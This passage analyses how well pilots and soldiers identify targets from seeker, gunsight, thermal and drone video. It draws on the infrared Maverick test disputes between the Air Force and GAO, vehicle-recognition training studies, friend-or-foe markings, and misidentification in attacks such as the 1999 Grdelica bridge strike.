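In a study by Lohrenz, twelve people flew a simulator with a moving map and searched for a vehicle such as a tank or a fuel truck. When Lohrenz moved the target from its expected place, they kept looking back and forth between the map and the view outside. It is encouraging that they noticed something was wrong and kept checking, but Lohrenz notes that the high speed of an attack leaves a pilot little time to compare a map with the ground.

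In a separate comparison, the participants found targets best, and with the lowest workload, when the display showed mission symbols without the detailed map underneath. They did significantly worse with the map alone. A simple display saves time when the briefing is right, but a pilot might need the missing map details to notice when the briefing is wrong.

The briefing can also influence people other than the pilot. A pilot who sees a blurred vehicle on the bridge may report "launcher in sight" to the controller who passed on the original sighting. The controller may take this as independent confirmation, even though the pilot identified the vehicle as a launcher largely because the controller had said there would be one.

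## Did missile flight tests show that pilots could find valid targets?

Flight tests of the infrared Maverick recorded how often pilots chose the wrong target, which cockpit simulators rarely showed. The results led to a long dispute between the Air Force and the audit office of Congress. On most of these flights, the pilot searched for a target, locked the seeker onto something and announced a launch, but the missile stayed on the aircraft. Testers could check a video recording to see what the seeker was following.

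By 1976, Pentagon officials accepted that the missile's technology worked but were not convinced that pilots could use it in battle. They ordered a test at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in February 1977. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984) reviews the test, in which two A-7 pilots and two A-10 pilots flew 23 missions and made 105 passes that counted towards the results. Some missions simulated close support of ground troops, with a controller guiding the pilot towards tanks that fired blank rounds. In others, the pilot looked for a column of tanks on a road marked by burning vehicles. A valid target was a tank or an armoured personnel carrier. Any other source of heat, such as a burning hulk or a tree, was invalid.

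The testers counted valid targets in 59 of the 105 passes, or 56 percent. A separate office that studied countermeasures counted only 55. Major General Howard Leaf of the Air Force complained that even this small difference altered a basic result of the test. GAO concluded that the testers had no clear rules for which passes to count or which targets to call valid. The testers also gave some pilots credit for a valid target even though the seeker had stopped following it just before the launch call.

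In the other passes, the pilot usually either gave up or locked onto an invalid target. These failures have very different consequences, because a pilot who gives up hits nothing. The public report omits the percentage for each.

The pilots could seldom recognise a tank from the picture alone. The testers reported that at launch the pilots were rarely close enough to classify a tracked vehicle by its heat. They also relied on movement and on what was happening around the vehicle, and the test conditions helped them a great deal. In the close-support missions, the tanks fired blanks while the pilot was looking for a target. In the others, the column always used the same road and the hulks stood in the same six places. Some pilots learned the layout so well that they could pick out unlit hulks. An A-7 pilot found the target area on four passes but could not pinpoint it on another attempt after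 daybreak, when the fires were harder to see.

GAO thought that the test conditions had probably inflated the results. All four pilots were better than average, and they flew over the same 1.5 by 2 kilometre target area throughout the test. The controllers gave them details such as where the road forked and which way the tanks were moving. The American M60 tanks that stood in for Soviet T-62s were about ten feet high, while a T-62 is seven feet high, so a pilot would have to be about 30 percent closer to a T-62 to see as much vertical detail.

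Practice may have mattered less than this criticism suggests. GAO checked the data and found no steady improvement in the pilots' ability to choose valid targets during the test, although the testers believed the pilots had improved. However, the same pilots had flown all the practice missions, so they may already have known the area well when the counted passes began.

The testers concluded that the missile had "impressive capabilities" and should meet its requirements. A House subcommittee reviewed the same data and recommended against paying for the next stage of development. Its chairman cited problems with finding targets, locking onto them and distinguishing them from other objects. Congress released the money after a second test in Europe in early 1978, on the understanding that further tests would settle the remaining questions.

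### Passes, launches and hits

In the next major test, from February 1981 to August 1982, the testers measured success in several ways. The first was the abort rate, the share of passes that pilots gave up because they could not find a target within an acceptable time, which nobody had defined. The testers also measured how often pilots found a valid target, as a share of all passes and of simulated launches.

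It makes a large difference whether success is measured per pass or per launch. Suppose pilots make 100 passes, give up on 25 and launch on the other 75, with 60 missiles going towards valid targets and 15 towards something else. The success rate is 60 percent per pass and 80 percent per launch. A pilot who gives up whenever the picture is doubtful will tend to do well per launch but badly per pass.

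The other measures were the range at which the pilot locked on and the time between levelling the wings for the attack and locking on. Long ranges and short times help the aircraft survive, but they also give the pilot less detail and less time to check it. A pilot who does well on these two measures may therefore be less certain of the targets chosen.

The Air Force fired 26 infrared Mavericks in its test program and scored 20 direct hits. This hit rate is useful evidence about the missile's guidance, but it doesn't measure how often a pilot looking for a target would choose the right one.

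### What the 1981–82 results show

Pilots flew the new test at five sites in Kansas, Florida, New York, California and Utah, using the A-10, F-16, F-111F and two versions of the F-4. GAO (1983) obtained the full results, but the public version of its letter omits the secret figures, including those in the tables of abort rates, valid targets, lock ranges and times. The auditors also hoped to interview the pilots but could not promise them confidentiality. The public evidence therefore contains few figures and almost nothing from the pilots except what the Air Force chose to publish.

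The definition of a valid target also changed with the mission. In most missions, a valid target was a vehicle standing in for a Soviet one. When F-111Fs attacked a simulated fuel store, the valid targets were a large fuel bladder and 192 oil drums, but not the two empty enclosures nearby. A single test pilot flew all of these missions and knew the fuel store's exact location in advance.

Overall, the pilots met the Air Force's minimum standard for launching at valid targets. The percentages are missing, but the text divides the ten kinds of mission into three groups by how often their launches succeeded.

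| Success per launch | Missions |
|---|---|
| Highest | A-10 in close support, with the enemy tanks firing; F-4E, F-16 and F-111F against forces on or near the battlefield |
| Middle | A-10 in close support, with a second armoured force firing back; A-10 against forces on or near the battlefield |
| Lowest | F-4G against air defences; F-111F and F-16 hunting convoys together; F-111F against the fuel store |

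The two dividing lines are probably the Air Force's goal and its minimum standard. If so, four of the ten mission types fell below the minimum even though the combined result met it.

The A-10 results suggest that choosing a target was harder when a second armoured force was present, as it would be in a real battle. Without the figures, it's impossible to say how large the difference was or whether chance could explain it. In the convoy missions, the F-111F found the vehicles with its Pave Tack targeting pod, tried to attack them and then told the F-16 where they were. Both aircraft were still in the lowest group, so better information about where to look did not guarantee a good choice.

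Other comparisons also suggest that cueing had limits. Cueing aids increased the range at which pilots found the target area more than the range at which they locked on. The Air Force's test centre blamed the smaller gain in lock-on range on poor forecasts of how far away the seeker could lock. Another likely reason is that a pilot who knows where the target is still has to wait until the seeker can show it.

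The surviving text of the letter gives a 25 percent abort rate for passes with cueing aids. GAO says the rate was lower for pilots searching by eye. This does not prove that the aids made searching harder, because pilots used them on different aircraft and missions.

According to the letter, the overall rate of finding valid targets rose from Fort Polk to the European test of 1978, then fell in 1981–82. At Fort Drum in New York, where the weather was similar to Europe's, pilots also did worse per launch than they had in the European test. The later test may have been harder because it covered more aircraft and more kinds of attack, but its results do not support the idea that pilots' choices had steadily improved along with the missile.

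### The Air Force's replies to GAO

The dispute became public after GAO sent its first letter on the missile in June 1982. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted, GAO concluded that the missile had shown "limited success" under "relatively benign test conditions". The Defense Department replied that GAO had relied mostly on data from 1977 and 1978. The objection was fair at the time, because the full results of the new test did not come out until December 1982. GAO used those results in its May 1983 letter and concluded that five of the six problems it had raised remained.

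The Air Force's strongest figure came from Assistant Secretary Alton Keel, who told Congress in 1982 that operational tests had shown a 60 to 80 percent probability of acquiring a valid target. It's unclear from the magazine's account whether this was per pass or per launch. If it was per launch, 20 to 40 percent of launches were at something else. If it was per pass, some of the failures were aborts and the missile's record was better. Either way, "valid" meant that the object was on the testers' list, which is easier to establish than whether a real vehicle belongs to the enemy.

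The Air Force said that pilots could lock onto armoured vehicles "with a high degree of confidence", had no difficulty separating them from other vehicles, and were not confused by burning hulks and oil barrels on the range. This would be an improvement on Fort Polk, where pilots had sometimes locked onto fires, especially when trees hid part of the flames and gave them a more regular shape. But the Navy's 1979 ship experiment had shown that confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy. The Air Force did not publish how many missiles were launched at trucks, fires and other invalid objects, which would have settled the question.

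The pilots' familiarity with the test ranges was also in dispute. They had trained in the areas where they were later tested, and some missions included up to 15 passes. By the tenth pass, a pilot might recognise a hill or a road junction and know where to point the seeker without learning much from the picture.

The Air Force answered that pilots in a war would also fly repeatedly over the same area, with detailed briefings on the targets. This was a reasonable description of the war it was preparing for, in which thousands of Soviet vehicles would advance through parts of Germany that American pilots had studied. But a pilot who knows the ground from earlier missions doesn't necessarily know where the vehicles are today. The Air Force also said it had directed aircraft towards the targets from different distances and directions to make the small ranges less predictable. Even so, the pilots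 knew the test areas well, so the tests couldn't show how much worse they would do somewhere new.

GAO objected that visibility was good on all but one of the test missions, and that the exception was a test of countermeasures. The Air Force pointed instead to humidity, which had been typical of a European summer or winter in most of its tests. Humidity was relevant because humid air can absorb infrared even when visibility is good, and the chance of finding a target did fall as humidity rose. But fog, low cloud and rain cause additional problems, and the test included only seven passes in light drizzle. The drizzle reduced the distracting heat in the background but also hid landmarks that pilots used to navigate.

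### Looking through a drinking straw

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force answered the drinking-straw complaint by saying a pilot would seldom have to search a broad area with only the seeker as a guide. The Fort Polk testers had already reached much the same conclusion, finding that the missile was unsuitable for searching unless the area was small or full of targets, and that cueing to the target area was essential. They also recommended a seeker with two fields of view so that pilots could see more of the area. The critics were therefore right that the seeker gave a poor view for searching, but the Air Force had not planned to rely on it for that. The two sides still disagreed about how often pilots would have the help they needed.

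The test pilots did not always have that help even when the equipment was on the aircraft. Awkward switches on the Pave Tack pod and inconsistencies in how crews selected the missile's field of view created an excessive workload. One live launch was supposed to use the pod but went ahead without it because the pod was not working. The F-4G carried a sensor for finding enemy radars, but the sensor's directions to the missile disappeared when the crew steered the seeker by hand.

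Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test had proved the missile compatible with both systems. The Air Force's test centre had rated this part of the test satisfactory because the problems looked correctable. Nobody had corrected them when GAO wrote in May 1983.

There was even less evidence on workload for a pilot flying alone. At Fort Polk, pilots reported a workload problem on three missions, the only A-10 missions flown under complete cloud cover and in fairly high humidity. A contractor blamed turbulence. The testers had planned a comparison with the two-seat F-4, but the Pentagon cancelled those flights, partly because the A-7 and A-10 pilots seemed to use the missile easily and partly to save money. The 1981–82 test included two-seat aircraft, but the testers drew no separate conclusion about how well pilots coped alone.

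### The revised plan for attacks near friendly troops

The Air Force's 1979 plan required pilots to tell friendly from enemy targets before firing near their own troops. This applied particularly at night and in poor visibility, when pilots would most need the infrared seeker. In January 1983, Tactical Air Command, which was responsible for the aircraft that would carry the missile, made firing near friendly troops depend on either a condition missing from the public text or "other means of differentiating friend from foe".

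The new plan suggested using laser spots, instructions from controllers, and joint attacks by A-10s and helicopters. The joint attacks would make it easier to tell the two sides apart. In some situations, A-10 pilots might have to fly close enough to see the target themselves and use their cannon instead of the missile.

The revision was a sensible response to what the seeker could show. Two months later, Air & Space Forces Magazine acknowledged that no device could tell enemy tanks from friendly ones at a reasonable standoff range. Major Nicolai, the A-10 test pilot, was more optimistic in the same article, saying most attack pilots knew tanks well enough to distinguish Soviet armour from friendly. But he said he would probably not use the infrared Maverick when friendly troops were in extremely close contact with the enemy, except in a dire emergency.

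The revised plan relied on outside help, so a high rate of "valid targets" is weaker evidence that pilots could identify the enemy through the seeker. The plan also made that help more important, but the tests had not fully examined it. For example, GAO noted that the use of Pave Penny depended on a condition the 1981–82 test had not covered. The public text omits that condition.

Tactical Air Command told the auditors that the revision was also meant to address the Defense Secretary's office's concerns about how the Air Force would use the missile, and to help justify continued funding for production. The same revision replaced "adverse weather" with "reduced visibility", for which officials gave examples such as haze, camouflage and flying into the setting sun.

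GAO concluded that one of its six original problems had "ceased to exist" because the Air Force had changed the missile's intended use. The public letter omits the problem's name, but the context suggests that it was telling friend from foe at long range. The change in intended use did not help pilots see a tank any better at the same distance.

### Joint tests with friendly forces on the ground

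A flight test can measure how often pilots mistake friendly forces for enemy ones only if both are on the ground and the testers count attacks on each. Fort Polk had no friendly ground forces, so any tank a pilot locked onto there was a valid target. Some missions in the 1981–82 test included two opposing armoured forces, but the public letter doesn't give the number of locks on the defending side.

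A better opportunity had come in 1979 with TASVAL, a joint Army and Air Force test in California. A-10s and attack helicopters supported a friendly tank company against an enemy tank battalion. The A-10s used their cannon and the television version of Maverick. GAO found that the testers collected data on shots at friendly forces but left them out of the analysis. They counted a shot as valid only if its target was unknown or not friendly.

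The rule excluded the most important evidence on whether pilots could tell the two sides apart, though it may have made it easier to calculate how many enemy vehicles the aircraft could destroy. GAO's report does not give the number of friendly targets the pilots fired at. The testers also had no figure for some other shots, because their instruments could identify the type of target but not the particular vehicle.

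Such mistakes were probably less likely in TASVAL than they would be in a war. The test assumed that aircraft would arrive before the two ground forces became mixed together, although jets and helicopters had taken different amounts of time to answer a call for help in an earlier test. TASVAL also used no smoke, and pilots had a long practice period to learn the ground. Even a complete count of attacks on friendly forces would therefore probably have been lower than in a war.

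SEEKVAL, a joint test that ran from 1973 to 1976, dealt more directly with finding targets. It compared ways for aircrews to find ground targets in close support of troops and assessed two kinds of simulator for studying the problem. GAO's list of joint tests gives SEEKVAL's purpose and cost, about $6.1 million, but no results.

### Follow-on tests

The Defense Secretary's office took the complaint about familiar ranges seriously and asked the Air Force to test target-finding on unfamiliar ground. The Air Force agreed to do so in a follow-on test planned for October and November 1984. Pilots would train and test on separate ranges if possible, or at least at separate sites. Each F-16 pilot would fly two missions and each F-111 pilot five, with only two valid passes per mission. The two approaches would differ by at least 90 degrees so that the pilot had a different view on the second pass.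 This was a much better test than 15 passes over a familiar range, and the plan shows that the criticism had merit, although the Air Force had publicly rejected it.

Public reports do not give the rate at which pilots found valid targets in the later tests. Eleanor Chelimsky, who had signed GAO's 1983 letter, told a House panel in *Weapons Testing* (1988) that a review of six weapon systems, including the infrared Maverick, found that none had faced sufficiently realistic conditions in operational tests. Some crews knew the test range, and some targets were hotter, more plentiful or less likely to be camouflaged than in combat. To keep the testimony unclassified, Chelimsky did not say which problems applied to which weapon, so the testimony does not prove that the Maverick pilots again had an easy search.

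The findings specific to the Maverick concern how the Pentagon reported its test results. Congress created a test office in 1983 to give it independent reports on how weapons performed. The office reported that the Maverick's testing was adequate and its performance satisfactory, but Chelimsky found that the evidence supported neither conclusion. One analysis omitted key factors, which made the missile's performance look unrealistically good. Several other Pentagon offices raised doubts about both the testing and the missile's effectiveness before and during the meeting on full production. The auditors found no sign that the test office had tried to answer those doubts.

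## Can an operator tell friend from enemy, or soldier from civilian?

In the Maverick tests, pilots had to find the right type of target. In a war, an operator looking at a tank also has to know whose it is and whether the law allows an attack on it. A sharper picture helps most with identifying the type of tank. It helps show whose tank it is only if the two sides use different equipment or markings. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on things a camera can't show, such as what people are using a building for.

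During the Cold War, American soldiers could usually tell which side a tank belonged to from its model, because the T-54 was Soviet and the M60 was American. Army researchers relied on the same link when they asked people to call a vehicle "friendly" or "threat" and then name it, since the vehicle's model determined the correct side. Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, also tested friend-or-foe judgements and naming as separate tasks, using infrared pictures of modern armoured vehicles. A high friend-or-foe score in such an experiment means people knew which army normally used each vehicle.

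### Naming vehicles through a helicopter gunsight

In the 1970s the US Army planned for its attack helicopters to fire at Soviet armour from more than 3,000 metres away, and its doctrine required crews to identify a target by eye before attacking. Haverland and Maxey (1978), in *Problems in Helicopter Gunnery*, tested whether crews could do this. Twenty helicopter pilots each sat in a parked helicopter and looked through its 13-power gunsight at 1/87 scale models, placed 34 or 46 metres away to imitate ranges of 3,000 or 4,000 metres.

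The five vehicles were the American M60 tank and M113 troop carrier, the British Chieftain tank, and the Soviet T-54 tank and ZSU-57-2 anti-aircraft gun. Each pilot saw every vehicle from five directions and had up to 15 seconds to say whether it was friendly and name it.

All the pilots had received formal training in identifying vehicles. They correctly classified 86 percent of the vehicles as friend or enemy and named 61 percent correctly. The best pilots made no mistakes, while the worst classified only 64 percent correctly as friend or enemy, and one pilot named only 8 percent correctly. Pilots who reported more hours of earlier training did no better than the others.

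The front view was the hardest. Pilots correctly judged whether a vehicle was friendly or enemy 72 percent of the time from the front, compared with 86 to 91 percent from other directions. Only nine of the 20 pilots recognised the T-54 as a threat when it faced them. This matters because an attacking tank usually shows its front to the troops it is attacking and to any helicopters behind them.

The pilots also made mistakes that could have killed allies. They often took the Chieftain for a Soviet vehicle, and when they misidentified the M60, they chose a threat vehicle almost as often as a friendly one. Misidentifying the ZSU-57-2 was less serious, because they nearly always confused it with another Soviet vehicle.

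Haverland and Maxey then trained the pilots for no more than half an hour, telling them the right answers and pointing out the features that distinguished each vehicle from similar ones. Afterwards, the pilots put 99 percent of the vehicles on the correct side and named nearly as many, with only five seconds to answer. They were looking at the same models through the same gunsight, so most of their earlier mistakes came from not knowing which differences mattered rather than from a lack of detail in the picture.

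The training didn't help the pilots much with a tank they hadn't practised on. At the end, each pilot saw a French AMX-30. Only three of the 20 named it correctly, and seven took it for a Soviet T-54 or T-62. They did better with an unfamiliar Soviet vehicle, the PT-76, which 18 recognised as a threat and 12 could name.

Haverland and Maxey described the viewing conditions as ideal. The models stood alone in daylight, and the helicopter wasn't vibrating in flight. The pilots looked directly through the gunsight, so no camera or screen reduced the detail.

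### How much of the training lasts

Soldiers need to recognize more than five vehicles and remember them for longer than an afternoon. Heuckeroth, Smith and Shope (1988), in *Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System (TAATS)*, tested a three-day course that taught 30 vehicles in about four hours of lessons. The test had 60 slides, two of each vehicle. The table shows average scores for 19 soldiers who took the course twice, three or six weeks apart.

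| When the soldiers took the test | Slides named correctly | Slides put on the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first course | 1.1 | 28.6 |
| After the first course | 7.3 | 39.8 |
| Before the second course | 5.1 | 38.8 |
| After the second course | 12.1 | 42.8 |

Guessing "friendly" or "threat" every time would give about 30 correct answers out of 60, so the soldiers started with almost no ability to tell the sides apart. They could also answer "don't know", which may have lowered their scores slightly. After two courses, they still answered wrongly or said "don't know" for more than a quarter of the slides. Heuckeroth and colleagues estimated that soldiers would need eight or nine courses to name 80 percent of the slides, assuming that each course helped as much as the first two.

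These results are much worse than the helicopter pilots', but the tasks were very different. The pilots learned five vehicles instead of 30, and nearly all the pilots practised until they had named every vehicle correctly twice in a row. They took the final test after a short rest.

The soldiers quickly forgot much of what they had learned. In a larger group of 48 who had taken the course once, soldiers named an average of 9.6 slides the day after training and 5.4 about three weeks later. Their friend-or-threat scores fell less, from 40.1 to 35.9. Heuckeroth and colleagues started with 180 soldiers, but many missed sessions, so even this larger group included only about a quarter of them.

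Three weeks later, with no further lessons, the 48 soldiers named 6.9 slides on average. They probably improved because a National Guard division had come to their base to train, bringing several of the American vehicles in the test. When the researchers left out those vehicles and two others at the base, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

Soldiers may learn friendly vehicles by being around them, but they are seldom around the enemy's. The day after the course, the 48 soldiers correctly named the American M109 howitzer in about 60 percent of its slides and the Soviet BTR-60 troop carrier in 2 percent. An operator who knows only the friendly vehicles may still do fairly well by treating anything unfamiliar as hostile, but this would put allies with unfamiliar equipment at risk.

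### Why heat pictures mislead

Infrared seekers and gunsights add another difficulty, because soldiers have to learn what a vehicle looks like in infrared. The engine and exhaust are usually hot, and friction warms the tracks and wheels. Dyer and O'Kane write in *CVIPlus* that the US Army issued its first thermal sights for anti-tank weapons in the 1970s without any material for teaching soldiers to identify targets through them.

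CVIPlus was a computer program meant to fill this gap. The version that Dyer and O'Kane tested contained real thermal pictures of 14 vehicles from eight directions, by day and by night. In three experiments with a total of 126 soldiers, thermal identification scores rose by an average of 34 percent for vehicles the soldiers had practised on and 6 percent for the others. In two of the experiments, practice also cut their average time to answer from 15 seconds per thermal picture to 7.7. O'Kane and O'Connor tested thermal training software with another 109 soldiers and found that learning the shapes and positions of the hot spots significantly improved recognition.

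Even the faster time of 7.7 seconds is nearly twice the four seconds the Navy's analysis allowed for inspecting a ship. The comparison is rough, because the soldiers weren't under time pressure and had to choose among 14 names, but a pilot with a few seconds to lock on couldn't work at that pace.

Soldiers also confused friendly and enemy vehicles in thermal pictures. Early in one experiment, they named 83 percent of vehicles correctly from the side but only 60 percent from the front or rear, where they confused the American M1 tank with the Soviet-designed T-72 and the American M2 infantry vehicle with the Soviet-designed BMP. After practising on closer views, soldiers named 71 percent of vehicles correctly at longer simulated ranges, but only 53 percent of BMPs. Some confusions remained even after extensive training.

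Learning vehicles in small groups made soldiers seem better at identifying them than they were. In another experiment, soldiers practised on two or three vehicles at a time until they passed a test on each group. When all eight appeared together, their scores ranged from 44 percent for a Soviet anti-aircraft gun to 78 percent for the M1. Dyer and O'Kane concluded that soldiers have to practise telling each vehicle from the ones it most resembles.

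An army can partly predict which vehicles its soldiers will misidentify. Keebler, Bohil and Higgins, in *Predicting and interpreting identification errors in military vehicle training using multidimensional scaling*, asked people learning to identify tanks how similar the tanks looked. The ratings predicted more than 80 percent of the confusions. Before sending troops to fight alongside an ally, an army could use such ratings to find which of the ally's vehicles its soldiers were most likely to mistake for the enemy's.

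### When the hot spots change

The pattern of heat on a vehicle changes with its recent use and surroundings. A tank that has just driven several kilometres has a hot engine and warm tracks, while the same tank after a night under the trees may have neither. GAO's 1983 letter on the Maverick quotes a 1979 report by Thomas Johns of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that present and recent conditions changed a tank's heat signature more than the type of vehicle did. Two pictures of one tank can therefore differ more than pictures of two different vehicles taken under the same conditions.

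The CVIPlus pictures covered only part of this variation. The researchers had each vehicle driven for 20 minutes before taking the pictures and left the engine idling, so the engine and exhaust were warm in every picture. A soldier trained on these pictures might not recognise the same vehicle with its engine cold.

Dyer and O'Kane tested the effect of sunlight. Soldiers who had trained on night pictures, with hot areas shown in white, then tried pictures with hot areas in black. They scored 88 percent on night pictures and 79 percent on daytime ones. In the sun, the outline of the turret tends to stand out more, while parts of the suspension often look cooler than their surroundings. Similarly, GAO thought the 1981–82 flight tests suggested that the infrared Maverick performed better at night than by day.

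During the Maverick tests, the Air Force tried to forecast how much warmer or cooler a target would be than its background, but rated the accuracy of these forecasts as deficient. Aircrews still wanted them, partly to know whether to look for a bright shape or a dark one. Snow could make a target stand out more or less, depending on the snow's depth and the recent weather.

Thermal identification is still possible despite Johns's finding. A long gun barrel or turret outline can distinguish a tank even when its hot spots change, if the picture shows enough detail and some difference in temperature. At long range, however, the operator may see only a few bright patches, the parts of the picture that vary most with the weather and the vehicle's recent use.

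### When both sides have the same tank

Knowing every vehicle model doesn't help an operator tell friend from enemy when both drive the same one. Melfi and David's *Is That T-72 Friendly?* describes this problem in recent exercises at an American training centre in Germany. In one, Allied Spirit 25-01, a Lithuanian brigade commanded American, Lithuanian and Czech units. Both the Czechs and the force playing the enemy had T-72 tanks. American observers on the ground and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted the Czech tanks.

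Some of them may have named the tank correctly. They wrongly assumed that a Soviet-designed vehicle must be hostile, a sensible rule when the Army was preparing to fight the Soviet Union. In another exercise, Combined Resolve 25-01, an American brigade made more than 40 misidentifications, which included reporting several friendly BTR troop carriers as enemy. Melfi and David, who were trainers at the centre, don't say how many vehicles the soldiers identified correctly, so an error rate can't be calculated.

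One recommendation is better training in the Recognition of Combat Vehicles (ROC-V), especially for drone operators. The Army's current ROC-V test mostly uses still pictures from the front and side, often of poor quality. A drone operator sees vehicles from above, sometimes in infrared, and rarely practises identifying them through the drone's own camera. Training on pictures from that camera could help operators notice the small differences between national versions of a tank, if the pictures are sharp enough to show them.

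Software wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. The AI tools that some units used at the training centre could only sort vehicles into broad groups such as tracked and wheeled. A better program might recognise every T-72, but it would still need other evidence to tell a Czech crew from an enemy one.

Melfi and David also want a second person to check each identification before anyone fires, and they suggest pairing drone operators with artillery observers, who know more about the battle. This would help most if the second person had separate information, such as the Czech unit's position, because two people watching the same video could easily make the same mistake. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, describes failure to identify the target as the last in a chain of mistakes that leads to friendly fire, after earlier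 ones such as failures of navigation and communication. An operator who knows that friendly tanks are on the next hill may not need to recognise them from the video.

### Panels, beacons and coded replies

Armies also mark their vehicles so that friendly forces can recognise them. A marking is useful only if the operator's sensor can show it. A brightly coloured cloth panel stands out to the eye or a colour camera in daylight, but its colour doesn't appear in a thermal picture. For thermal sights, armies use panels with a surface that gives off little heat and reflects the cold sky, so the panel looks like a cold patch on a warmer vehicle. It works best under a clear sky and at an angle that reflects the sky towards the viewer. Mud or equipment stowed over it can hide it.

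The panel also has to be large enough in the picture. At 5.5 km, the imaginary 250-line seeker from the earlier example puts only about half a cycle across a panel 60 centimetres wide. An operator usually needs 0.75 cycles for an even chance of noticing the panel, which this seeker would provide at 3.8 km in the 1.5-degree view and 1.9 km in the 3-degree view. A pilot who locks on from farther away may never see the panel.

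A flashing beacon can be small, because a camera can show a bright point of light without resolving its shape. Many military beacons flash in near infrared, which people can't see but night-vision goggles can. A thermal seeker also detects infrared, but at much longer wavelengths, so it won't show the flash. A pilot wearing goggles could therefore see a soldier's beacon that doesn't appear on the missile operator's screen.

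Electronic systems can identify friendly forces without relying on the picture. Military aircraft have used them since the Second World War. One radio sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's radio answers with the right code. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2004) reports that armies had not adopted such a system for ground vehicles because it was expensive and friendly fire had seemed too rare to justify it. Attitudes changed after the 1991 Gulf War, as anti-tank weapons could hit targets at longer ranges. In 2004 the US Army and Marines were testing a version called the Battlefield Target Identification Device.

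A correct reply is strong evidence that a vehicle is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that it is an enemy. Its equipment may be broken, or it may be a civilian lorry or belong to an ally without the equipment. The same is true of panels and beacons, so an operator who treats every unmarked vehicle as hostile will protect marked friendly forces but endanger civilians and unmarked allies.

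### Identifying people and what they carry

People are much smaller targets than tanks. Donohue reprints results from John Johnson's experiments in the 1950s, in which detecting a standing soldier took 1.5 cycles across the smallest dimension, recognition took 3.8 and identification took 8. For a person half a metre wide, the imaginary seeker's narrower view would provide enough detail for detection at about 1.6 km, recognition at 630 metres and identification at 300 metres. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in just over a second.

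Lucien Biberman, a specialist in imaging systems, later defined identification as describing a target to the limit of the observer's knowledge, such as telling that a man is a policeman. An operator who doesn't know what the local police wear could fail at this even with a perfect picture. Infrared images don't show the colour of a uniform, and a white flag may look the same as a green one.

An object in someone's hands is harder to identify than the person. At 300 metres, the finest bar that the imaginary seeker can show is about three centimetres thick. A rifle barrel or a spade handle would appear as a faint line, no more than about one bar wide. To tell them apart, the operator would have to see the rifle's stock and magazine or the spade's blade, which the person's body might be hiding. Video can help, but only if the operator has time to wait for the person to turn round.

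Fairly accurate judgements can still produce many mistakes when few people are armed. Suppose an operator watches 100 men, of whom ten carry rifles and 90 carry tools, and judges each object correctly 90 percent of the time. The operator would recognise nine of the ten rifles but would also mistake nine of the 90 tools for rifles. Half of the 18 men who seemed to have rifles would be carrying tools.

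Even an operator who correctly recognises a rifle can't tell from it whether the man is a soldier, because police officers, guards and farmers may also carry one. Soldiers aren't always lawful targets either, since the law protects those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A civilian can lose protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. The operator therefore often has to judge what a person is doing, which may not be visible in any single frame.

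A man digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or repairing a water pipe. A sharper picture might show the spade clearly without showing why he is digging. Watching for an hour might help more, if he lays a pipe or runs a wire to a hiding place. Someone who knows the area might also know whether the village has lost its water supply, or whether people there usually work at night to avoid the heat. An operator who first sees the man ten seconds before lock-on would have to get this information from someone else.

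## What went wrong when people chose targets from video in combat?

Experimenters know the correct target in a simulator or flight test, but after an attack in combat, investigators usually have to work out what the operator saw and why it was misleading. Official inquiries and news organisations have examined four attacks in enough detail to establish this, at least in part.

| Attack | Where the picture came from | Time to judge it | Deaths |
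|---|---|---|---|
| Grdelica bridge, Serbia, 12 April 1999 | The weapon's own seeker | Less than 7 or 8 seconds after a train appeared | At least 10 |
| Djakovica convoy, Kosovo, 14 April 1999 | The pilots' own eyes, with video from the aircraft | Up to half an hour for the main convoy | About 70 to 75 |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, 29 August 2021 | Drone | Eight hours | 10 |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, 1 April 2024 | Drones | About half an hour | 7 |

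These four cases can show how a choice goes wrong, but they can't give an error rate. Armies and journalists investigate attacks that kill the wrong people, but nobody publishes a matching list of the attacks in which operators chose correctly or decided not to fire. Other mistakes never become public.

They also leave out attacks on friendly troops. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American A-10s fired Mavericks at two British Warrior armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers.

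### A train on the Grdelica bridge

During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge, which NATO considered part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The bomb hit a five-carriage passenger train. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found that at least ten people died. Human Rights Watch (2000) put the number at 20.

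General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, gave the official explanation the next day. Clark said the pilot had launched the weapon from many miles away and could not see the bridge directly. The pilot guided the weapon by its video, on a screen of about five inches, and was concentrating on the point he wanted to hit. With less than a second to go, he noticed a flash of movement, which was the train, but it was too late to steer the weapon away.

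The operator had correctly identified the bridge and aimed at it. He didn't know that a train was coming, and an operator can easily miss one because the seeker's picture covers less ground as the weapon approaches. Suppose a weapon with a 3-degree view flies towards a bridge at 250 metres per second, across the line of the track, while a train approaches the bridge at 60 km/h. Eight seconds before impact, the picture reaches 52 metres to either side of the aim point, but the front of a train that will arrive at the same time as the weapon is still 133 metres away. Four seconds later, both distances have halved, so the train is still out of view.

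The real train arrived slightly before the bomb, which cut its second passenger coach in half. If about 50 metres of the train had already passed the aim point, its front would have entered this imaginary picture about five seconds before impact. The actual speeds and field of view may have differed, but a train could have stayed out of sight until the last few seconds.

How much time the operator had is disputed. Clark showed journalists the video, in which the train seems to rush onto the bridge. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau reported months later that the video had run at three times its real speed. Jamie Shea, NATO's spokesman, told Amnesty that analysts sped up the tape because they had so much to review each day. That may explain why a fast copy existed, but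 the triple speed made the operator's warning time look a third as long as it was.

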